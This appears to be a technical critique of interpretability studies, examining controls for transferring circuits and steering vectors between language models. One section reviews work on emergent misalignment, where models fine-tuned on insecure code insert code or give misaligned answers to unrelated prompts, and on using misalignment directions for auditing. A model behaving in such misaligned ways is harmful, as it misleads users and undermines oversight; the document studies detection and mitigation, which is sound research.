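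Permuting the columns of a trained $W$ gives each target component a score meant for another one. The resulting circuits score lower, between 0.25 and 0.30, so it matters which target components rank highest. This would be true of any good circuit, including one found without the source model.

Scrambling the source scores is the control aimed at the source model's contribution. It keeps the trained $W$ and shuffles which source component has which score. On subtraction and ARC-Challenge the circuit falls to the floor. On ARC-Easy it still scores 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the intact transfer, so about two thirds of the gain over the floor survives. One possible reason is visible if $s$ is split into its mean $\bar s$ and the deviations $d$ from it:

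$$\hat s = \bar s\,(\mathbf{1}W) + dW.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of ones, so $\mathbf{1}W$ lists the column sums of $W$. Shuffling changes $d$ but not the first term. If training has given large column sums to the target components that are generally useful, those components can rank highly even when the source scores are in the wrong order.

The abstract says that the method "consistently outperforms simple baselines", which is true from 1B to 3B in the table above, but the results are weaker for the other model pairs. In 15 comparisons on unseen tasks across the three pairs of Qwen-2.5 models, the transferred circuit beats the scrambled scores in 8, loses in 6 and ties in 1. Against the permuted columns it wins 5 and loses 9. Many of the differences are only a few hundredths, so the transferred Qwen circuits seem indistinguishable from the controls on most tasks. Transfer between Llama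 models can also do worse than a control. From 3B to 8B on ARC-Challenge, the intact transfer reaches 0.25 and the scrambled scores reach 0.49.

A single draw of a random control is also unreliable. With another attribution method, an untrained $W$ from Qwen 1.5B to 3B scored 0.39 on multiple choice, evidently by chance, while the best transferred circuit scored 0.30. Repeating each random control, say twenty times, and reporting the spread would show how far above 0.25 a circuit must score to be distinguishable from a random control.

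### Breaking the correspondence before training

All of these controls damage $W$ or its input after training, or skip training. The control most needed here would train $W$ normally on source scores that contain no information about the source model's circuits.

Suppose every example of a task comes with the same source scores $s$, and that $t$ is the list of target scores that would make the best circuit. The matrix

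$$W = \frac{s^\top t}{s s^\top}$$

gives $sW = t$ exactly, whatever numbers $s$ contains. Training in the same-task regime could therefore find an excellent circuit from 528 random numbers. Scrambling $s$ afterwards would ruin the result, because $W$ had learned to expect those particular numbers, and one would wrongly conclude that the source circuit had supplied the information.

On unseen tasks the source scores have more to do. With plain gradient descent, each update to $W$ is the product of a training task's scores $s_i$ and some list of changes to the target scores. Leaving aside the starting values of $W$, the prediction for a new task is therefore

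$$\hat s_{\text{new}} = \sum_i (s_{\text{new}} \cdot s_i)\, u_i,$$

where $u_i$ adds up the changes made for training task $i$. The new task receives a blend of circuits learned on the target, weighted by how similar its source scores are to those of the training tasks. That is still a real use of the source model, which could reveal, for instance, that addition resembles subtraction. But it doesn't require any head in the small model to correspond to a head in the large one.

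Retraining $W$ with each task's source scores shuffled, using a different fixed shuffle for each task, would distinguish these possibilities. If scores on unseen tasks did not change, $W$ would be producing a generic circuit that suits most tasks. If they fell to the floor, the source scores would matter. Holding out tasks less similar to the training tasks would then show whether the source scores do more than identify similar tasks.

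*Fair Fact-Checking* breaks the correspondence at the right stage. The design of its controls is useful, although the method works within one model at a time, so its scores don't measure transfer between models. The method corrects a model's true-or-false verdicts on claims in languages other than English by shifting and rotating the activations at up to three layers to align them with those for the same claims in English. The table gives the AUROC of the verdicts on held-out claims, averaged over eight models. The results in the upper part are also averaged over seven languages.

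| Condition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other languages, untouched | 0.820 |
| Fitted shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| Fitted map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| English, untouched | 0.870 |
| English, mapped to itself | 0.870 |
| English, inverse map | 0.842 |

The broken-pairing control, which Murphy and Brostow used, fits a new map to shuffled pairs. That map fails here too, so the gain depends on pairing each claim with its correct counterpart. An earlier version of the method, which added a single steering vector for the language, failed this control in four of six models, so the researchers abandoned it.

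Their rule for passing a control is too lenient, though. A control passes if it scores below the full method, but a random rotation also scores far below the untouched model, which means that it badly damages the activations. Its low score is therefore unsurprising and does little to explain the rise from 0.820 to 0.853. The random shift is more informative about that rise because it does no damage and produces no gain.

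The random rotation is also much larger than it needs to be. For Llama 3B, its distance from the identity, measured as in McCann's experiment, is about 78. With only 750 claims, many rotations fit equally well, and the smallest of them has an average distance of 39 and gives the same AUROC as the one used. A random rotation of that size would be a fairer comparison.

The inverse map moves English activations towards another language's frame and lowers the score by 0.028, as expected if the map's direction matters. But any unnecessary rotation might lower the score as much, so this control needs its own control. Mapping English to itself checks that the procedure changes nothing when there is nothing to correct.

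Most of these controls have counterparts for circuits. One could retrain $W$ on mismatched scores, give it source scores from the wrong task, or use the target model as its own source. In the last case the components correspond perfectly, so a poor result would point to a problem with the training rather than with the pair of models.

### The multiple-choice results with the floor subtracted

Shao and colleagues measure recovery as the transferred score divided by the native score, without subtracting the floor. For multiple choice, their summary uses the better of the same-task and unseen-task results. The last two columns below are not in the paper. They are calculated from its rounded scores, with the untrained $W$ as the floor.

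| Pair | Floor | Transferred, best | Native | Reported recovery | Floor subtracted, best | Floor subtracted, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103.3% | 105% | 105% |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50.0% | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 44.7% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 27.8% | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 32.7% | 14% | 8% |
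| Qwen 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29.1% | 6% | 6% |

For Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B, subtracting the untrained matrix's score of 0.25 gives $(0.30 - 0.25)/(1.07 - 0.25) \approx 0.06$. Without that subtraction, an untrained matrix would get $0.25/1.07$, or 23%, so the reported 27.8% is little evidence of even partial success. On the unseen task, the transferred circuit scores exactly 0.25, so the corrected result is zero.

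Only the 1B to 3B result survives unchanged, and it has the weakest native circuit in the table. The native score in each of the other rows is more than double that in the first, while the transferred score stays between 0.30 and 0.51. Most of the variation in recovery therefore comes from its denominator, the native score.

In some other cases, the uncorrected ratio is meaningless. For IOI transferred from Qwen 0.5B to 3B with one of the other attribution methods, the reported recovery is 100.2%, but only because the transferred and native circuits both score 0.25, which means that neither restores anything.

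Taking the best regime for each task also raises the scores. If three results had the same true value and equal, independent noise, the highest would on average lie 0.85 standard deviations above it. The regimes do differ in more than noise, but someone facing a new task wouldn't know in advance which would score highest. The choice matters little from 1B to 3B, where the mean over tasks is 0.46 for the best regime and 0.44 for the unseen-task regime. From 3B to 8B the means are 0.47 and 0.38, so after subtracting the floor, choosing the best regime raises the average gain from 0.13 to 0.22. Each control has only one score per task and damages the matrix trained for unseen tasks, so the right comparison is the intact result from that regime.

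### Native circuits that hardly work

From 1B to 3B, the transferred circuits beat the native ones most clearly on addition and subtraction, where the native circuits score 0.26 and 0.25. The native circuit for IOI scores 0.28. If smaller circuits restore nothing, a score of 0.28 means half the components restore less than 8% of the behaviour. The native tool has failed on all three tasks. With 0.25 subtracted from both scores, the recovery fraction for addition would be $(0.51 - 0.25)/(0.26 - 0.25) = 26$, and for subtraction the denominator is zero.

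These transfers may still be valuable, because a circuit that scores 0.51 when the controls score at most 0.34 includes something the controls miss. But its lead over the native circuit mainly shows that attribution patching worked poorly on the target model, much as Gemma-2 9B's own French steering vector worked less well than a transferred one.

Better native circuits may well exist. For Llama-3.1 8B, Arad and colleagues compared methods that score components with methods that score the connections between them. The simplest component method scored 0.26 on IOI, 0.27 on arithmetic and 0.26 on both halves of ARC. A gradient method for connections scored 2.08 on IOI, 0.99 on arithmetic, and 1.04 and 0.98 on the two halves of ARC. The comparison is not like-for-like, because choosing connections allows a finer selection than choosing whole components, but it does show that a component score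 of 0.26 can be a failure of the method when the behaviour is fully recoverable.

The native scores also depend on details of the procedure. Arad and colleagues report 1.69 for the simplest component method on multiple choice in the 8B model, while Shao and colleagues report 0.38 for the method of the same name. The two groups used different test sets and may have counted circuit size differently. It would be a mistake to call either number an upper bound.

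### Where the advantage over native circuits comes from

Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution works better on small models, so the small model gives a cleaner signal than the large model gives about itself. Their results for native circuits count against this. Averaged over the six tasks, these circuits score 0.31 in the 1B model, 0.38 in the 3B model and 0.73 in the 8B model (the 1B figure appears under a slightly different method name). For both addition and subtraction, the 1B model's native circuit scores 0.25. The source scores therefore don't yield a working circuit in the 1B model, yet the circuits derived from them reach about 0.5 in the 3B model.

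Transfer in the opposite direction, from 3B to 1B, is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. Transferred circuits average 0.44 to 0.48, while the native circuits average 0.31. A cleaner signal from a smaller model can't be the reason, because the source is the larger model.

The training of $W$ is a more likely cause. $W$ is trained on thousands of interventions in the target model, with a loss that rewards restoring the model's normal output, and the evaluation measures nearly the same thing. Attribution patching involves no such training and doesn't test the circuit that results from its estimates, so $W$ should beat it even with an uninformative source.

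An ablation in the paper supports the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues trained $W$ without interventions, using regression to predict the target's native attribution scores. The average CPR fell from 0.38 to 0.31 in the same-task regime, from 0.45 to 0.33 on related tasks and from 0.44 to 0.31 on unseen ones. The source scores and the form of the map were the same, so the interventions account for the difference. The comparison is a little unfair to regression, because the native scores it was trained on were useless for three of the tasks.

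A proper native reference would train the mask $m$ directly on the target model, without the source scores but with the same loss and examples. On a familiar task, this would show how good a circuit the training can find on its own. On an unseen task, a single mask trained on the other five tasks would show how well a generic circuit performs. The transferred circuit would have to outperform that mask before any of its performance could be attributed to the source model.

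### Holding out whole tasks

Testing on new examples of a training task shows only that $W$ hasn't memorised the training examples. A $W$ trained and tested on the same task could work even with random source scores, so even good results on this test are weak evidence of transfer. Holding out a whole task is a much more demanding test, and the paper rightly does this.

From 1B to 3B, the averages are 0.38 for the same task, 0.45 for related tasks and 0.44 for unseen tasks. The related-task average covers only four tasks, drawn from addition, subtraction and ARC. On those four, the unseen-task average is 0.46, so the map does at least as well when trained on five other tasks as when trained on the closest one alone.

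It would be surprising if a map really worked better on unseen tasks than on the one it was trained for, and the amount of training data may explain part of this result. For multiple choice, the same-task regime had 110 training examples and the unseen-task regime had 65,170. For addition, however, the unseen-task regime scored higher (0.51 against 0.29) with slightly fewer examples (30,880 against 34,400). Perhaps training on several tasks prevents $W$ from fitting components that matter only for one set of prompts. Shao and colleagues warn that the regimes don't have matched budgets, and giving each regime the same number of examples would be an easy improvement.

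"Unseen" also covers very different distances. When addition is the unseen task, subtraction is among the training tasks. When ARC-Challenge is unseen, $W$ has trained on ARC-Easy and on other multiple-choice questions. Only IOI has no close relative in the set, which makes it the best test of whether the map generalises. The results there are mixed:

- From Llama 1B to 3B, the unseen-task circuit scores 0.31, and scrambled source scores reach 0.28.
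- From 1B to 8B, both score 0.33.
- From 3B to 8B, the transferred circuit scores 0.57, compared with 0.28 for scrambled scores, 0.25 for permuted columns and 0.63 for the native circuit.
- From GPT-2 small to medium, the transferred circuit scores 0.25 and the native circuit 1.42.

The 3B to 8B result is the paper's most convincing evidence of transfer. The native circuit works, the training tasks contain nothing similar, the controls stay near the floor, and the recovery fraction is $(0.57 - 0.25)/(0.63 - 0.25)$, or about 0.84. But this is a single score, and on ARC-Challenge the scores transferred between the same two models do worse than scrambled ones, so one would want to see the result repeated across several training runs.

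A stricter version would hold out families of tasks, removing both kinds of arithmetic from training to test addition and all multiple-choice questions to test ARC. With six tasks, that leaves very few to train on. A map with 370,000 weights is unlikely to learn a general correspondence between components from three or four kinds of task, so a fair test probably needs dozens of tasks.

### A more flexible map

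Shao and colleagues also replaced $W$ with a small two-layer neural network and trained it with the same kind of loss. The table gives the average CPR for scores moved from Llama 1B to 3B.

| Map | Same task | Related task | Unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Nonlinear | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

The nonlinear map's gain over the floor is nearly twice the linear map's on the same task, but less than half the linear map's on unseen tasks. Its unseen-task scores on multiple choice and both halves of ARC are 0.27, barely above those of an untrained matrix.

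A network trained on only a few sets of source scores can memorise the circuit that goes with each, like a lookup table. A memorised circuit will often suit a closely related task, but the network has no matching circuit for a new, unrelated task. If the experiment had included only familiar and related tasks, the nonlinear map would have looked like a clear improvement, and its average of 0.50, against 0.38 for the native circuits, would have suggested excellent transfer.

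Linear maps can be too flexible as well. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, a ridge map fitted to the same 750 pairs as the rotation scored 0.786, which is worse than leaving the model alone. The map discards the part of a new activation that lies outside the span of the fitting examples, but that part is at most 1.7% of the squared length. Most of the harm presumably comes from how the map stretches and shrinks directions inside the span. Murphy and Brostow found the opposite ranking between language models, where their ridge map beat their rotation. The right amount of flexibility evidently depends on the data available to fit the map. Scores on the fitting tasks can't determine it, because they tend to favour the more flexible map. The map should be chosen on one set of held-out tasks and its final score taken from another.

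## Misalignment directions mapped across four model families

A steering vector can be compared with a random vector of the same length, a simple test that circuit scores don't allow. If the random vector changes the behaviour just as much, the effect doesn't depend on the chosen direction. Syed (2026) ran this test on directions mapped between model families in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, and results that had looked like successful transfer failed it.

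The study is about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated requests. Syed fine-tuned one small chat model from each of four families (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and Ministral 3B) on the same 6,000 or so examples of insecure code. All four began inserting code into answers that didn't need it.

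### Counting code in 115 answers

Syed gave each model 115 prompts on subjects such as deception, power-seeking, flattery and harmless facts, and used a text-matching rule to count the answers that contained code or references to insecure programming. Before fine-tuning, each model gave 4 such answers. Afterwards, Qwen gave 76, Llama 72, Ministral 50 and Gemma 43. The rule agreed with human labels on all 60 answers checked.

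The count excludes misaligned answers in plain English, such as one that recommends deceiving a colleague, but includes harmless answers with a stray snippet of Python. Syed describes the prompts as non-coding, but fifteen of them are about coding, and code may be appropriate in those answers.

The count also varies between runs. Without steering, Llama gave 72 answers containing code in the first run and 83, 79 and 82 in later runs. A change of about ten answers could be noise, but Syed calls a direction causal if it removes as few as two code answers.

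### The native direction and the secure-code control

Syed recorded each model's last-layer activation at the final token of every prompt, before and after fine-tuning, averaged each set, and subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average to get a direction $v$. This method counts every activation of the fine-tuned model as misaligned, even when the answer that follows is aligned. So $v$ describes how fine-tuning changed the model, which could be due to the insecurity of the code or to training on so much code of any kind.

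A second fine-tune of Qwen, on secure code with identical settings, was meant to test whether the insecure-code direction reflects what the model learned or the fine-tuning procedure. The insecure-code direction distinguished the two versions of Qwen with 99.6% accuracy, and their means were 95.5 standard deviations apart along it. For secure code, the accuracy was 50.0% and the distance was 0.0. Syed concludes that the direction reflects what the model learned.

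This is a good control, but a secure-code fine-tune that had failed to load would produce exactly these two numbers, and training on thousands of examples usually moves the activations at least a little. Syed doesn't report how many of the secure-code model's 115 answers contained code. That count would show that the fine-tune was active, and whether code in unrelated answers is specific to insecure-code training. Syed believes the control is new to research on emergent misalignment, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also compares the responses of base, secure-code and insecure-code versions of four much larger models.

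To steer a fine-tuned model, Syed subtracted $\alpha v$ from the activation at the last prompt token, tried $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and kept the best result. The native directions removed code from between 21 and 51 answers. They also worked on 12 prompts that were not used to extract them, reducing the number of answers with code from 24 to 5 across the four models. Adding $v$ to the original models had much less effect. Qwen's count rose from 4 to 14, and the other three stayed at 4.

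### Six apparent transfers

Syed then fitted a ridge map $W$ for each of the twelve ordered pairs of models and subtracted the mapped direction $vW$ from the target model. In six pairs, the number of answers with code fell by 13 to 46. Qwen's mapped direction reduced the number of such answers from Llama by 46, from 79 to 33. Llama's own direction reduced it by 51, from 83 to 32, so the mapped direction achieved 90% of the native effect.

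Three controls followed, each with a vector as long as the one under test:

- a random direction
- an orthogonal direction, which is a random one with its component along the tested direction removed
- a direction from the wrong layer (for native steering) or the wrong source model (for mapped steering)

A direction passed a control if the control vector achieved less than half of its reduction.

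| Direction | Unsteered | Steered | Reduction | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, native | 70 | 32 | 38 | pass | pass | pass |
| Llama, native | 83 | 32 | 51 | pass | pass | pass |
| Ministral, native | 55 | 17 | 38 | pass | pass | pass |
| Gemma, native | 49 | 28 | 21 | fail | pass | pass |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | 43 | fail | pass | fail |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | 46 | fail | fail | fail |
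| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | 23 | fail | fail | fail |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | 25 | fail | fail | pass |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | 20 | fail | fail | fail |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | 13 | fail | fail | fail |

The mapped directions failed 16 of their 18 tests. Syed writes that they failed all 18, but the detailed results include two passes. Subtracting a mapped direction removes code, but so does subtracting a random vector of the same length, so the reduction isn't evidence that the map carried any information about misalignment.

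The pass marks don't show how bad the failures are. If the random vector removed code from 23 of Llama's answers, just enough for the direction from Qwen to fail, the recovery fraction would be $(46-23)/(51-23)$, or 0.82. If it removed code from 46, the fraction would be 0. Syed writes that the controls performed comparably, which suggests a fraction near 0, but only the counts could confirm it.

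### What the failures establish

The random and orthogonal controls are practically the same test. In Qwen's 1,536-dimensional space, a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of 0.03 with any given vector, so making it orthogonal to that vector changes it very little. Yet the direction mapped from Gemma to Qwen failed one control and passed the other. Gemma's native direction failed with the default random seed and passed with three other seeds. Random vectors evidently differ greatly in their effects, so a verdict based on a single draw is unreliable.

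The Llama result is weak evidence for or against transfer from Ministral. Llama's count was 69 with steering and 72 in the first run without it. A control needed to remove code from only 7 answers to cause a failure, and regenerating the answers can have that effect.

Syed doesn't define the wrong-source control further, but it presumably uses another family's misalignment direction, mapped into the same target. If the families shared a misalignment direction, that vector should work too. We would therefore expect the maps to fail this control if transfer succeeded, so their five failures on it shouldn't count against them. The case against the maps rests on the random and orthogonal controls, which they failed 11 times out of 12.

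These 11 failures are hard to reconcile with the native results unless the mapped vectors were much longer than the native ones. In Llama, random vectors as long as the native direction changed the count by at most 2, but random vectors as long as the direction from Qwen removed code from at least 23 answers. The layer and position were apparently the same, so length is the obvious explanation. Syed doesn't report the lengths, or rescaling the mapped vectors as Chen and colleagues did. The direction from Qwen might still have worked at the native length, where a random one would not. The experiment can't rule this out, because it tested the mapped directions only at strengths where almost any vector worked.

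Where the vector is added may contribute to the problem. If Syed's vector is added after the last layer, as the description suggests, no later layer can carry it to other tokens. It then directly affects only the first token of the answer, and affects the rest only through that token. A strong push in any direction could change the first word and so divert an answer that would have opened with code. It might also produce nonsense, which contains no code either. Syed's definition of a causal direction excludes incoherent answers, but the results include no measure of fluency.

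### Maps fitted on 115 prompts

Extraction of the directions, fitting of the maps and evaluation of the steering all used the same 115 prompts. The narrowest of the four models has 1,536 dimensions, so the maps had far too little data. With the source activations as the rows of $X$ and the target activations as the rows of $Y$, ridge regression gives

$$vW = \big[vX^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\big]\,Y.$$

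The expression in brackets is a list of 115 numbers, so the mapped direction is always a weighted sum of the target's activations on those 115 prompts. The map discards any part of $v$ outside the span of the source's activations. A random direction in Qwen would keep only about $\sqrt{115/1{,}536} \approx 27\%$ of its length inside that span. How much of $v$ lies in the span is unknown.

Syed's formula for the map also has no offset. The 115 weights need not sum to zero, so $vW$ may contain much of the component that the target's activations share. Subtracting that component would disturb the model whatever the source direction was.

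The fixed penalty, $\lambda = 1$, also did not have the same effect on every source. It adds $\lambda/n$, about 0.009 here, to the variance along each direction. In the larger models that Sadeghi and Becker measured, the average variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. If Syed's models differ in the same way, the penalty nearly halves the length of an average direction mapped from Llama and leaves one from Gemma almost unchanged. Syed found that Gemma's directions worked in all three other models and Llama's in none, and recommends choosing reference models on that basis. But this pattern could be due more to the lengths of the mapped vectors than to how the families represent misalignment.

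The results show that these twelve maps, at these strengths, produced no demonstrably specific effect. Syed's conclusion that they mark the limits of linear transfer between architectures is broader than the results support. Syed suggests nonlinear maps instead, but a map with more parameters would need even more data than the 115 prompts could provide.

### Better-fitted maps

Linear maps can carry a specific effect between these families. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge maps between 11 chat models, including the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models that Syed used. For each map, they included an offset, fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions and chose the penalty using held-out examples. They then transferred a refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They added it to the target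 model, at the middle of the network in most cases, and counted refusals of 64 new, harmless prompts.

The transferred direction produced 54% of the native effect on average. This rose to 102% when the fitting data also included 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, without labels. Random directions in the target model produced 1%, and random source directions sent through the map produced 0%. All vectors in a given target had the same length, so the transferred directions had no advantage in strength.

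To explain the difference between the maps, Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much of a direction the fitting data covers. If $X_c$ holds the source activations with their mean subtracted and $\delta$ is the source direction, the coverage is

$$c = \frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad S = (X_c^\top X_c + \lambda I)^{-1}X_c^\top X_c.$$

This value is near 1 if the source activations vary enough along $\delta$ for regression to learn where to map it, and near 0 if they hardly vary along $\delta$. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2% of the refusal effect. The calculation requires no labels and nothing from the target model, so Syed could use the activations already collected.

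Some of the contrast with Syed may be due to the different behaviours tested. A random vector is unlikely to make a model refuse a harmless request, but many kinds of disturbance can stop it writing code. Inducing a behaviour is a harder test than suppressing one, and Syed reports no attempt to make a model write code with a mapped direction.

It is also unclear what data would cover a misalignment direction. Adding the two kinds of prompt that the refusal direction separates is enough to cover that direction, but Syed's direction separates two versions of a model. Fitting the map on both versions of both models would cover it, but would also fit the map to the native direction it is supposed to predict. With 230 paired activations and a weak penalty, the map reproduces the target activations almost exactly, so it would send the source's average change almost exactly to the target's, which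 is the native direction. Syed's maps evidently weren't fitted this way, since several had no effect at all. One could instead run the original models on texts containing insecure code or malicious advice and check whether coverage rises. Armstrong and colleagues' results make this worth trying, but they don't show that it would work.

### Screening without a floor

Syed is more optimistic about using the mapped directions as probes, and concludes that cross-family screening is feasible, meaning that an auditor could use a direction from one misaligned model to check models of other families. The table shows how accurately each mapped direction separated the target's activations before and after fine-tuning. The number in brackets is the reduction in answers containing code when Syed steered with the same direction.

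| Source | Into Qwen | Into Gemma | Into Llama | Into Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | – | 23% (0) | 77% (46) | 72% (25) |
| Gemma | 77% (43) | – | 87% (23) | 90% (20) |
| Llama | 75% (0) | 93% (0) | – | 80% (0) |
| Ministral | 85% (1) | 90% (0) | 92% (13) | – |

High accuracy is almost no evidence here that a direction will work for steering. Five directions separate the two versions with 75 to 93% accuracy, but steering with them removes code from at most one answer.

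The screening claim also needs a random baseline, because fine-tuning moved the activations so far that a random direction might separate the two versions well. Syed required the accuracy to exceed a baseline based on the median, but did not test random directions or random maps. If the activations spread equally in all directions, the distance between the two versions along a random direction would typically be the native distance divided by the square root of the width. For Gemma that is $614.4/\sqrt{2{,}304}$, or about 13 standard deviations, enough for perfect separation. For Qwen it is 2.4 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of about 89%.

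A random direction is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way, and if it points the wrong way, the accuracy would be close to 0 instead of 100%. Gemma's results look rather like this, with accuracies of 23, 90 and 93% and confidence intervals that run from 20% or less up to 97%. For Llama and Ministral, the same estimate gives a floor of only about 58%, so the mapped directions may have carried some real signal there. However, activations don't spread equally in all directions, so this estimate can't replace a measured floor. The best way to measure one would be to send random source directions through the same maps.

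Even a direction that beat this floor might only detect that someone had fine-tuned the model. An auditor needs to tell insecure fine-tunes from harmless ones, so the test should include a secure-code version of each target. Syed made one only for Qwen. The auditor also wouldn't know what the model had been trained on. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted a direction from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code, then removed it from a version of the same model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased, whereas removing the medical version's own direction reduced it. If a direction can fail between two fine-tunes of one model, a good result across families on insecure code would be weak evidence about other kinds of misalignment.

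### How many random directions, and how strong?

Suppose the mapped direction were no better than a random one. Among $B$ random directions and the mapped one, each would be equally likely to have the largest effect, so the mapped direction would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. The p-value is therefore

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random directions with at least the same effect}}{B+1}.$$

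*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) derives this formula for simulated tests in general. One random direction can't give a p-value below 0.5, and the four seeds tried for Gemma can't give one below 0.2. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions, and with only 19, the mapped direction has to outperform all of them. If six pairs are tested together, the simplest correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/6 for each pair, which takes at least 119 random directions per pair.

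Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran into this limit in *SteerCheck* when they compared one steering vector with three families of control vectors at a significance level of 0.01. With their initial 100 draws per family, the corrected p-value could be no lower than $3/101 \approx 0.03$, so no result could have passed. They used 320 draws per family for the final test.

A small p-value doesn't mean a large specific effect, because a mapped direction could beat all 19 random ones even if they achieved 90% of its reduction. Syed's 50% rule is based on effect size, but a direction would still count as specific under it if a random one did 45% as well. It is better to report the whole spread of random results and use their average as the floor of the recovery fraction.

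Each random vector should at least have the same length as the vector it is compared with, after scaling by $\alpha$, and be applied at the same layer and tokens. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) expresses this length as a share of the activation's usual length, which is easier to interpret because the same coefficient can produce quite different relative strengths in different models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that one raw coefficient displaced activations by 12 to 27% of their length across sizes of Qwen3. Larger models seemed easier to steer in this setting, but correcting the units, the choice of layer and strength, or the measure of success removed the trend.

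Vectors of equal length can still do unequal damage. Luo and colleagues explain this with an approximation for the shift $\kappa$ in next-token probabilities on unrelated text:

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^\top F v,$$

where $v$ has length 1, $c$ is the strength and $F$ describes how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is four times smaller for a random direction than for the real one, the random vector must be twice as long to have the same side effect. Luo and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Becker, therefore adjust the strength of every vector until $\kappa$ is equal. For Syed's experiment, one could also score the fluency of the steered answers and compare the mapped and random directions at the same loss of fluency. If they remove equally many code answers at every level, the effect isn't specific at any strength.

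### Random vectors that improve a score

Random vectors can move a benchmark score in the desired direction even when they do no obvious damage. In the multilingual school mathematics experiment mentioned earlier, from *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Llama-3.1-8B saw worked examples in English and then a question in another language. Its accuracy, averaged over 12 languages, was 61.01% without steering, 65.87% with a vector for the right language and 62.43% with random vectors of the same length. Random vectors thus produced 1.42 of the 4.86 points gained, or 29%, and the remaining 3.44 points depend on the direction.

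Much of the gain from random vectors may come from the search for settings. For each language, the experimenters tried six layers, four strengths and four choices of tokens on a validation set, and used no steering if nothing helped. With 96 combinations, even a useless vector will often look helpful at some setting, and a few of those settings may really help a little. The random vectors rightly went through the same search.

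On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, random vectors account for most of the gain. Llama scored 61.38% unsteered, 63.37% with random vectors and 64.31% with language vectors, so about two thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on the language direction. (The random vectors had length 1 in this test instead of a matched length.)

In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) give a case where the random vector changes the score a lot without achieving anything. They steered Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes speech as input, towards transcribing that speech. Their main measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken, which can exceed 100 if the model outputs many extra words. They used character error rate, the same measure for characters, on a second, multilingual collection of recordings.

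| Condition | Word errors, no prompt | Character errors, no prompt | Word errors, prompted | Character errors, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 239.9 | 159.7 | 4.18 | 28.6 |
| Random vector, same length | 196.7 | 178.1 | 4.31 | 29.7 |
| Transcription vector | 8.35 | 39.5 | 3.75 | 25.7 |

Without a written instruction, the random vector lowered the word error rate by 43 points. If the transcription vector had done only that, it would have looked like progress over the unsteered model, even though the model would still have made about two errors for every word spoken. On the second collection, the random vector increased errors. The transcription vector lowered the error rate to 8.35, a far larger improvement than any from the random vector, so its effect is clearly specific. With an instruction in the prompt, the differences are smaller, but the random vector raises both error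 rates and the transcription vector lowers both. Repeating the random-vector test would be useful there, because the word error rates differ by only about half a point.

### Controls that are harder to beat

A uniformly random direction is also a weak control because activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most others, and a random direction lies mainly along the low-variance ones. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) drew artificial activations with the mean and covariance of real ones and used the difference between two of them as the control direction. Perturbations along these directions changed GPT-2's output more than uniformly random perturbations of the same length.

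Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction had seemed to disturb GPT-2 far more than a random error of the same size, and researchers had regarded this as a defect of autoencoders. Compared with a better control, covariance-matched directions, the reconstruction disturbed the model about as much as expected, although the result varied between layers.

Controls can also be too similar to the vector under test. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from agreeing with a user's mistakes, using a vector that averaged the differences between 128 pairs of activations. At equal side effects, uniformly random directions had on average 26.5% of the vector's effect, and none of 320 matched it. For a harder control, they flipped the signs of a random selection of the 128 differences before averaging. Four of the 320 vectors made this way beat the original, which put the p-value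 above the 0.01 threshold. But all four were similar to the original, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, so their success is weak evidence that the original direction was irrelevant. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these similarities beside the p-value.

A good control for a transferred vector is the direction of an unrelated concept, sent through the same map and scaled to the same length. Random directions from the source model can test whether the map turns every input into a disruptive vector, and they had almost no effect on refusal in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment. Random directions drawn in the target model can't test this because they never pass through the map. An unrelated concept is a stricter test than a random source direction because the source model uses the concept's direction and the map may preserve it well.

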